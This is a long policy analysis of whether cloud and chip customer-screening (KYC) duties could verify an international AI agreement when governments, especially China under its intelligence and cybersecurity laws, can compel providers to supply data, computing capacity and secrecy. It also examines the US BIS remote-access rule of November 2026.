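# Government power over cloud providers and the limits of customer screening in AI agreements

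## What do customer-screening duties ask of clouds and chip vendors?

Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, is a legal duty on a firm to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want its product for. The firm must also keep records, report suspicious customers to the authorities and turn some customers away. Banks have screened customers for decades to combat money laundering. In 2023 researchers and at least one large cloud company proposed the same duty for firms that rent out computing power for AI. Since November 2026 the United States has imposed a version of this duty on companies that sell advanced AI chips or operate them in foreign data centers.

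An international agreement limiting some kinds of AI work could use the same duty. Large projects need so many chips that they usually have to go through a cloud provider or a chip vendor. That firm would become a gatekeeper, which controls access to computing power and is legally responsible for who gets it. But many governments can order their own firms to open their records, lend out their machines and keep quiet about both. Screening might then catch a private company that breaks the agreement, while the other parties learn almost nothing from it about what the government itself is doing.

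### Why large AI work passes through few hands

To train an AI model, computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a very large body of data. The work is mostly multiplication and addition, and people in the field measure it by counting the operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the government if a single training run used more than 10^26 operations.

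An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of those years, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Chips in real use fall well short of the peak, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, assume that a training run gets 34% of it. At that pace one H100 would need more than nine thousand years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs something like 38,000 of them on a fast shared network. (Heim and colleagues themselves put the number at around 60,000, which would fit a chip with roughly two thirds of that peak speed.)

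Few organizations own chips in such numbers. Those that do are called hyperscalers, and Heim and colleagues count among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta and Apple, along with the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Most other developers rent machines by the hour and control them remotely, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI relied on a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had arrangements with Amazon and Google. Meta mostly supplies itself, which is a problem for customer screening because a company running its own models on its own chips has no customer to screen. Heim and colleagues want the duty to cover such companies too, so that nobody can avoid it by labeling the work "internal".

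No binding agreement between states that limits AI development in this way is in force, so what one would prohibit is partly guesswork. The simplest version would forbid training runs above some number of operations, or allow them only under license. Negotiators might also borrow from the 2023 executive order, which had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required firms to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, which is about a hundred thousand H100s at their peak. An agreement could turn either reporting requirement into a limit.

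The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, which Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a meeting by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech shortly before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them, and he said they had agreed on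 a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He mentioned no limit on what either country may train and no duty on firms to screen anyone. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

### Three positions a state can hold, and four things it can demand

More than one government has influence over any data center. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The home state is where the cloud provider or chip firm has its headquarters. A supplier state controls the export of the chips or of the equipment used to make them. If an American cloud company fills a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, Malaysia is the host state and the United States is both the home state and a supplier state. If Alibaba runs a data center in Hangzhou, China is both host and home state, and the United States has influence only to the extent that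 the data center uses American chips or chips made with American technology.

Host and home states have the most direct power over a provider because they can reach its buildings, staff and bank accounts. A provider is compellable if its government can use law or other pressure to make it assist the government or stay silent. A government can make four different kinds of demand, and each damages a screening scheme in a different way.

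A government can demand data from cloud providers, including customer records, usage logs and, in some cases, the contents of a customer's files. Providers already plan for this, and Heim and colleagues list "an enforceable government request" among the ordinary reasons providers pass records on. Such demands do little to weaken screening, since a screening law is itself a standing demand for data.

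A government can also tell the firm to lend capacity or staff, such as ten thousand chips for a state laboratory or engineers to help run them. The government then becomes a customer itself, though the firm may have no customer file on it.

Requiring a company to alter its product goes further. In 2016 the FBI sought to make Apple write software to help it unlock an iPhone, and Apple resisted. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite this dispute as a sign of how strongly technology companies resist when security and privacy conflict. In an AI agreement, the product worth altering might be the monitoring software that counts a customer's chip-hours.

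Last, a government can issue a secrecy order, which legally bans a firm from disclosing that the government has made a demand. The order takes nothing from the firm by itself, but it can conceal other demands. If a provider has lent chips to a state project and may not mention it, its reports will look exactly like those of a provider with nothing to disclose.

A government with the power to make one of these demands does not necessarily have the power to make the others. For example, police may be able to obtain a customer's records with a warrant but have no law that lets them take over a cluster of servers. These powers differ a good deal between countries. Most of the argument depends on China, whose intelligence law places a general duty of assistance on every organization.

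### What the screening itself consists of

Egan and Heim made the first detailed proposal for screening cloud customers, in response to a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim thought a ban on renting would be too blunt. Exported chips stay abroad, but a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any moment, so they preferred monitoring such customers and restricting them only where there was reason to.

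They suggested a threshold of about the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that the duty would cover only a handful of customers. They wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient. Providers would monitor every large account and start the checks before a customer reached the threshold.

To establish its identity, a company above the threshold gives its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors, and the provider compares these with government registries. The provider then checks who owns the company, because anyone could be behind a new company with no adverse record. Egan and Heim use the American banking definition of a beneficial owner, which is a person who exercises substantial control over the company, directly or indirectly, or who owns or controls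 at least 25% of it. Each beneficial owner supplies a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.

The customer then states in general terms what it wants the computing power for, and whether it will sublet any of it. These statements are the weakest part of the procedure. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can collect them easily but has trouble verifying them, because training a model and running a finished one both use many chips, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

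The provider keeps recording how much computing power the customer uses and compares it with the stated purpose. It is a red flag if a company said it would serve a chatbot but runs its machines in the pattern typical of training. Other red flags in Egan and Heim's list are funding from an unclear source, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, directors with current ties to research institutes in such a country, and requests for far more computing power than the leading models of the day require. The provider also checks the customer against official blacklists, above all the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods.

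When a provider finds a match, it reports it to the government that imposed the duty, which in Egan and Heim's design is the US Department of Commerce. The provider keeps its records for later investigations. If the rules forbid the customer access, the provider refuses or ends service. Heim and colleagues rate this step as highly feasible for whole accounts, because providers close accounts all the time. When they wrote, providers could not block one model while the customer's other work continued, unless they looked at the customer's code or data.

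AI developers could evade customer screening in ways that bank customers already have. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and people responded by splitting their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could similarly split a training run across several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. Customers can also hide their identity behind shell companies, which gave the US Treasury enough trouble that it began to require registered companies to name the people who control them.

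### What a provider can tell without reading customer data

Cloud providers would lose customers if they opened their customers' files. Heim and colleagues therefore asked how much providers could learn from information they already hold for billing and maintenance. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers, and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

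The easiest thing to establish is quantity, which they call compute accounting. A provider knows which chips a customer has rented and for how long, and it can multiply:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × share of the peak actually achieved

A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 34% of their peak speed perform about 9 × 10^23 operations. A provider that does not know the utilization rate can assume 100% and calculate a ceiling, here about 2.6 × 10^24. If the ceiling is below the legal threshold, the provider needs to check nothing further, whatever the customer was doing. Finer measurements, such as counters on the chips, power draw and traffic between machines, bring the estimate closer to the true figure. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer who trains a model in stages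 with several providers can stay under the total at each one but still has to rent a suspiciously large number of chips every time.

It is harder to tell what kind of work the operations served. Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, keeps tens of thousands of chips in nearly constant use, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on such signals from a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They are rightly cautious about this result. The researchers who built the dataset ran most of the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of equipment, and nobody was trying to disguise a workload. Even at 95% accuracy, if errors fell evenly, a provider checking a thousand innocent jobs would get fifty false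 alarms, each of which could lead to a report to a regulator about a paying customer.

The table gives their judgment of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Does the provider already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
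| Activity inside each machine | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable until a provider can check them |

Hardware may eventually make it possible to verify the information in the last row. Recent chips, including the H100, contain a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which can be used to verify the program running inside without revealing it. A customer could then prove that it had used a certain dataset or run a certain safety test without disclosing anything else. Heim and colleagues describe this as promising but not yet proven in production.

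The third column covers customers who deceive an honest provider. Customers cannot tamper with the billing records, but the provider's staff can, and a provider under orders from its government might.

### The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The US rule that now makes screening a legal requirement grew out of the gap that Egan and Heim had described. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring a license for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The requirement took effect that November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) summarizes guidance from May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But BIS had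 advised for years that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. As a result, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers, and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

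BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication on November 19. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows that they are going to a data center outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP".

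TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of a chip's computing power in US export law. It is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same product. Twelve million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s. TechCrunch arrived at about 750, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

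A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running at 34% of peak performance, it would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the compute threshold in the 2023 executive order. Reaching that threshold would take it more than twelve years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the cluster-size threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a license.

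The license requirement covers access for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted. The requirement may also cover an otherwise unrestricted company that trains models for a Chinese client or supplies models to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which bases this reading on the preamble to the rule. A data center operator therefore has to ask who its customers' clients are as well as where the customers and their parent companies are headquartered.

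Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, meaning separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in one place, but the provision on linked sites suggests that BIS no longer assumes this.

The rule works as a screening duty mainly because of its standard of knowledge. In US export law a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Under section 744.24 an exporter, such as a chip vendor, must also obtain information about how the foreign data center screens its own customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not supply this information,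 BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The National Law Review (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep the records.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for permitted work and later rents them to a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its own license. This applies to whoever holds the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centers already serving restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule leaves unclear which existing prohibition those licenses would lift.

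The same lawyers doubt that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to control cloud services, and the bill has not become law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, such as those in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It invites companies that read the wording differently to report themselves.

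Chip vendors face further checks at other points in the supply chain. Since its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS has required due diligence from the factories that make and package advanced chips. Under the new rule, those factories must also apply for a license before they ship certain chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the recipient is American-owned. For American-owned recipients, the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of who received the chips, which chips they received, how many, and their TPP. Over time, those reports should give the US government a rough inventory of American-owned computing power in the five countries.

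The rule is an odd model for an AI agreement, though, because it sorts customers by nationality and depends little on what they do. Section 744.24 does not stop a French company from renting a hundred thousand chips in Norway and training whatever it likes, unless it is working for a restricted company. A Chinese carmaker that wants eight hundred chips for crash simulations needs a license. The only exemption based on purpose is for systems that do nothing except recommend products or content to users, and the companies involved have to file a report to use it. An agreement against certain kinds of AI work would instead require metering and classifying the work itself, for customers of every nationality. The US rule relies mainly on identity and ownership checks, which lawyers and compliance departments already know how to do, while metering for a treaty is largely untried.

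### Who punishes a gatekeeper that fails

Screening costs firms money and customers, so their compliance depends heavily on what happens if they neglect it. American banks are the standard example. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, reporting rose sharply across the industry.

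The bank's own government imposed that penalty, as is normally the case. Banking also has an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes common standards, lists countries that fail to apply them, and calls on its members to treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Each member state is responsible for putting the standards into law. Under an AI agreement of the same type, a cloud provider would answer to a regulator at home, which would answer to the government whose compliance the other parties want to check.

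The American rule departs from this pattern in one respect: the United States, as a supplier, can penalize foreign firms that it does not govern. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that foreign violators could face penalties including a place on the Entity List and a temporary ban on receiving American exports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Only the seller of something scarce can threaten these penalties, and they work for as long as the buyer needs further deliveries.

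In January 2026 BIS opened a route for exporting certain advanced chips to China under license. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the recipient in China will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) that the importer must vet its own customers and users, especially those on US blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries. A Chinese company thus promises the US government that it will keep the chips away from the Chinese military, among others. If it breaks the promise, BIS can refuse the next license. But the company's records, staff and servers are in China, and an American inspector would need the Chinese government's permission to see them.

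## What can China require of its cloud and chip firms?

Foreign critics of Chinese technology companies usually cite the National Intelligence Law. The standing committee of China's legislature passed it on June 27, 2017, and it took effect the next day. It gives powers to the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence. Any of these agencies could be the customer behind a secret AI project on a Chinese cloud.

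The legislature amended the law in April 2018. The current text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2018), appears to differ from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) only in Article 24, which now requires two more departments to help resettle people who have worked for the intelligence agencies. Commentary on the 2017 version therefore still applies. The table matches the main articles to the demands a government can make of a provider: data, capacity or staff, an altered product, and silence.

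| Article | Content | Demand it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and keep any of its secrets they learn | Silence; a general basis for the others |
| 12 | Agencies may form cooperative relationships with organizations and commission work from them | Capacity, staff or an altered product, by agreement |
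| 14 | Agencies may require "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | Potentially data, capacity, staff and an altered product |
| 16 | Officers with approval and credentials may enter restricted premises, question people, and consult or take files and articles | Data |
| 17 | Officers may take priority use of vehicles, communication tools, sites and buildings, or requisition them | Space for machines; perhaps the machines |
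| 28 | Obstruction brings workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime | Enforces the powers above |
| 29 | Leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work brings the same penalties | Enforces silence |

The law gives the agencies these powers for "intelligence work", which it never defines. The narrowest description is in Article 11, which directs the agencies to collect information about conduct that harms China's security and is carried out, directed or funded by foreign organizations, or carried out by people in China colluding with them. Training a large AI model is not obviously part of that task. Article 2 is much broader and requires intelligence work to support major national decisions and protect, among other things, the "sustainable development" of the economy and society. Under Article 22, the agencies are to use science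 and technology to get better at sifting and analyzing information. A model trained to read intercepted messages would easily fit Article 22, but an agency would have to rely on the breadth of Article 2 to justify a project to build the country's most capable general model, for industry as well as the army.

Article 14 is the most open-ended of the powers. Its wording does not exclude a demand for ten thousand chips or for a change to a provider's monitoring software. The agency must be acting lawfully and the help must be necessary, but the agency itself makes that judgment first, and a provider that disagrees has few ways to challenge it. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, found no explicit right to decline a request, no procedure for suspending an improper one and no provision for suing. Article 27 lets organizations report abuses of power, though Tanner suspects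 that they may have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves. He also quotes a corporate security specialist who worried that officers could turn up at a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical cooperation.

Several articles also refer to "relevant state provisions" that regulate how officers use their powers. These provisions could contain real limits, but Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might circulate the detailed rules only internally, in which case a foreign negotiator could not rely on them.

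Article 12 gets less attention than Articles 7 and 14, but the arrangement it describes, in which an agency commissions work from a cloud provider, may be more likely. The agency is a paying customer, so the provider has a commercial reason to do the work well, and compulsion would matter only if the provider refused.

### Could an agency requisition computing power?

In the Chinese text, Article 17 lists only vehicles, communication tools, sites and buildings as things officials can commandeer, so it does not name servers. Tanner's paraphrase adds "and other facilities", which would be broad enough to include servers, but in the Chinese text "facilities" comes later in the sentence, where the article lets officers set up their own workplaces, equipment and facilities.

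A lawyer for the state could still argue that a networked server is a communication tool, although the phrase more naturally suggests telephones and radios. The lawyer could also argue that a data center is a building, and that requisitioning a building includes the use of the equipment installed in it. The second argument is better, but neither fits Article 17 easily. The article requires officers to return what they took or restore it to its original condition when the task is over, pay the prescribed fees and compensate for any damage. These terms seem to be written for the temporary use of things like a car or a room for surveillance.

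A training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for three months could count as a task in this sense, but it would push out the provider's other customers, who would notice. An agency would get more from Article 17 by taking over an empty hall in a data center and installing its own machines there. The provider would not be renting out those machines, so its billing system would have no record of them or their users.

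The law contains no fine for a company that refuses, but the police can detain an individual manager for fifteen days without a trial. The detention is short, but a manager cannot know in advance what will trigger it, because the law does not define "obstruction" and, as Tanner points out, does not distinguish it from a failure to help.

### Laws that fit a cloud provider better

The Cybersecurity Law is less well known abroad but covers cloud companies more directly. Its current version took effect on January 1, 2026. Under Article 30, network operators "shall provide technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services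 through one, so every cloud provider qualifies. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months, and the police can request them.

"Technical support" most naturally means extracting logs, tracing an account or helping officers get into a system. It covers data, engineers' time and perhaps some software changes. Handing over a computing cluster for several months is hard to describe as technical support.

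An operator that withholds this support first receives an order to correct its conduct. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the responsible staff face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each, according to the provisional Japanese translation in JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026). (CSET's English version omits the article.) The maximum for the company is about $70,000, less than the price of one server with eight H100 chips. The amendment did raise other fines. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure now risk up to 10 million yuan if their security failures have especially grave consequences, which is twenty times the maximum for refusing to help the police. The fine for refusing is trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, so if such a company cooperates, the fine is probably not the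 reason.

Chip firms fit this law less well. Making chips does not make a firm a network operator, though running a network may. Article 14 of the intelligence law still applies to chip firms, because it applies to every organization. An agency might ask a chip designer to build in a hidden function, but a secret training project has a simpler requirement. It needs a willing supplier, bound to secrecy, that will deliver chips and leave them out of its sales figures.

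The Counterespionage Law adds powers of investigation. Tanner notes that its 2014 version already let officers enter premises, examine records and requisition property. The revision that took effect in July 2023 mainly widened the definition of espionage. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, warned American companies that the definition once covered only state secrets and intelligence, but now covers any document, data or object related to national security. It added that these laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. China could therefore reach a foreign cloud company through its local staff.

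The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is the statute that best fits the seizure of computing power. It allows the state to requisition civilian resources, including goods, equipment and facilities useful for defense, and obliges their owners to accept. A cluster of AI chips fits that category far more easily than it fits Article 17's list. But the state can use this power only after a formal decision to mobilize, which under China's constitution the standing committee makes and the president proclaims. The law is therefore suited to a war or an open crisis. A government that wanted to hide a training run would be unlikely to use it, because the proclamation would be public.

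### What a provider may tell a foreign verifier

Chinese law is firmer about what companies may disclose than about what they must provide. Suppose an AI agreement required Alibaba to report its largest customers to a verifier abroad, and one of them was a front for military intelligence. Article 7 of the intelligence law would forbid Alibaba to disclose any intelligence secret it had learned, and Article 29 would make the leak punishable. The criminal law is much harsher. Supplying state secrets to foreign organizations ordinarily carries five to ten years in prison, and life imprisonment in especially serious cases.

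A manager who wanted to obey the law would have trouble telling what it prohibits. Under the 2023 definition of espionage, a table of chip-hours by customer could count as data related to national security interests. *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a report from NKK, Sweden's national knowledge center on China, also describes a category called "work secrets". These are not state secrets, but the authorities can protect them because a leak might do harm. NKK thinks this category makes the rules even less clear. A sensible compliance officer would report nothing about any customer with government connections until someone in the government had approved it.

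Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious, ten times the maximum for refusing technical support to the police. Whether an international verifier would count as a foreign law enforcement body is uncertain, but BIS, the US export-control office, probably would. Chinese buyers of licensed American chips promise to screen their remote users, but if BIS asks a buyer for its customer list, the buyer may need Beijing's permission to provide it.

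Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires operators of critical information infrastructure, which can include cloud services, to store personal information and important data in China. They need an official security assessment before sending either abroad.

None of this would prevent China from carrying out an agreement it had signed. Article 36 provides for requests under treaties, and the legislature could authorize a standard monthly report in a single paragraph. But the government whose compliance the verifier wants to check would still have to approve each release, so it could hand over the records of every private AI developer in the country and withhold any file it wanted to hide.

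The officials who approved the release might not know about that file. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets its own security rules for military networks and has sole control of military intelligence. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the military's intelligence organs report only to those whom the commission designates, and the final text of the 2017 law dropped draft language that might have spread this authority more widely. A civilian regulator could therefore sign an incomplete report in good faith.

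### The dispute over the intelligence law

The best-known arguments about the intelligence law concern the fear that Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, would have to spy for Beijing in other countries. In May 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers found nothing in Chinese law that authorized the government to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors in its equipment. They also argued that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

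In January 2019, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling read the law more broadly, concluding that it applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese corporate groups. The firm read an English translation literally, in the light of public international law, and did not claim to know how Chinese lawyers would interpret the text.

This disagreement about territory does not affect a secret project in a Hangzhou data center, where the company, its staff and its machines are all in China. An agency might want the provider to falsify the software that meters its customers. If Zhong Lun is right about backdoors, no statute clearly authorizes such an order. But the agency does not need to falsify the software if it can keep its own machines from being metered.

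Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the *Financial Times* that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying". Article 11 supports him, since its wording focuses on foreign-backed threats. Tanner disagreed. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 obliged organizations to prevent and stop espionage, while the 2017 law obliges them to help the state gather its own intelligence. In his view, this moved their duties from defense to offense. He also noted that the May 2017 draft named "enterprises" and social groups among those who had to assist, while the final version has only "organizations". He doubted that this change helped companies much, because officers could still approach their staff as individual citizens.

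Tanner's reading seems to fit the text better, because Article 2 covers so many national interests that a purely defensive reading would leave much of it without effect. For an AI project, though, the distinction between defense and offense gives a provider little help. A model that finds software flaws can be used to fix them or to break into other people's systems, and any government can describe its most capable model as protection against a rival's. Even if Gu is right, a provider could object to an offensive project only if it knew what the project was for. Cloud companies generally do not read their customers' code, and an intelligence agency would have no reason to tell them the project's purpose.

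Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argued that Article 7 is weak in a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He thinks it far from clear that the article was meant to make people actively help gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and penalties apply only to those who obstruct intelligence work. That work must also proceed "in accordance with law", which may mean that other statutes apply, such as the one protecting personal information.

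On Daum's reading, a cloud provider that politely told an agency it had no chips to spare would probably not have broken any enforceable rule. Article 14 complicates this because it turns the general duty into a specific demand, and ignoring a specific demand comes closer to obstruction. Daum does not think the legal weakness would protect anyone for long, and he accepts that a company would find it hard to meaningfully resist a direct request from the police or state security.

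Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thinks parsing the articles of a statute is beside the point. In his criticism of the Zhong Lun opinion, he argued that a statute's limits matter only if somebody can enforce them against the party and the state, and that no Chinese court will. An agency can therefore ask a company for things the law doesn't entitle it to, and the company has nobody to appeal to.

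Clarke's argument that the law would not stop the government is the most persuasive of these for a hidden AI project. The other readings differ over what an agency may lawfully demand, which would matter only if a provider refused, the agency insisted and an independent judge decided between them. Secrecy makes that even less likely. That does not mean companies always obey. Chinese firms sometimes resist, and the government has had to use other means to get them to comply.

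### Pressure that needs no statute

The state owns some cloud providers outright. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom all run large clouds, and the party and government choose their leaders. An agency that wants capacity from one of them is therefore asking another part of the state.

Private companies have looser ties to the state. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in Beijing, a stake known as a golden share, and received one of its three board seats. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with three or more party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide for that organization's activities. It is hard to tell from outside how much influence these organizations have over a private firm's contracts, and it probably varies. But through them the party has people inside the company who know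 what it is doing.

Regulators have the more obvious power, because a cloud company needs licenses to operate and official goodwill to expand. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2019 that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, then forced the company through a long restructuring. By September 2021 Ant's consumer credit service had announced that it would share its data with the central bank. More than loan data was at stake in the listing, so the case does not prove that regulators punished Ant for withholding data or that the punishment made it comply. It does suggest that a large technology company can withhold commercially valuable records for a year or two, and that the government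 can make doing so very expensive.

The state has also intervened directly in the supply of computing power. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator apparently did this without a published legal order. A regulator with that power can presumably also tell companies how to allocate the chips they own.

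Chinese authorities were demanding data from companies before any of the laws discussed here were passed. In 2004 state security officers obtained account information about the journalist Shi Tao from Yahoo's Chinese operation. Shi had sent a summary of a party directive to a website abroad, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it was legally required to comply.

There is much less evidence that cloud providers secretly lend capacity to the state. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving customer data and AI services to the Chinese military. Alibaba denied it. A rival government's accusation is weak evidence without the underlying intelligence, and even if the memo was accurate, Alibaba may have been selling a service willingly. There appears to be no public case of an agency using Article 14 or Article 17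 to take over a provider's chips, but few such cases would be likely to become public, since disclosure would be an offense.

In a better-documented case from late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that servers all over the world relied on. The company followed normal practice among security researchers and reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry learned of it later, from someone else. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

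## What can other governments require of theirs?

American, British and Australian laws also let governments compel technology companies to help them and to keep that help secret. Legislators wrote most of these laws for surveillance, so they cover the data a provider holds, such as email, and sometimes the design of its product. A government that wants to train a prohibited model needs chips, and a different kind of law lets it put its own orders for computing capacity ahead of those of a company's other customers.

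### American powers over data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court that sits in secret approves the program once a year in general terms, and the government then sends directives to individual companies. The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Grayer (2026) explains in *FISA* that internet companies must give access to traffic on the main lines of the network, and email providers must hand over messages to or from particular addresses. The government's privacy oversight board has also mentioned, but not described, a "highly sensitive technique" authorized only in 2022.

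A directive under Section 702 can require a company to provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect communications, in a way that keeps the collection secret. An agency could probably use this wording to put its own filtering equipment in a data center. It would be very hard to argue that "facilities" also includes ten thousand chips for training a model, because the company has to provide only what the agency needs for the collection.

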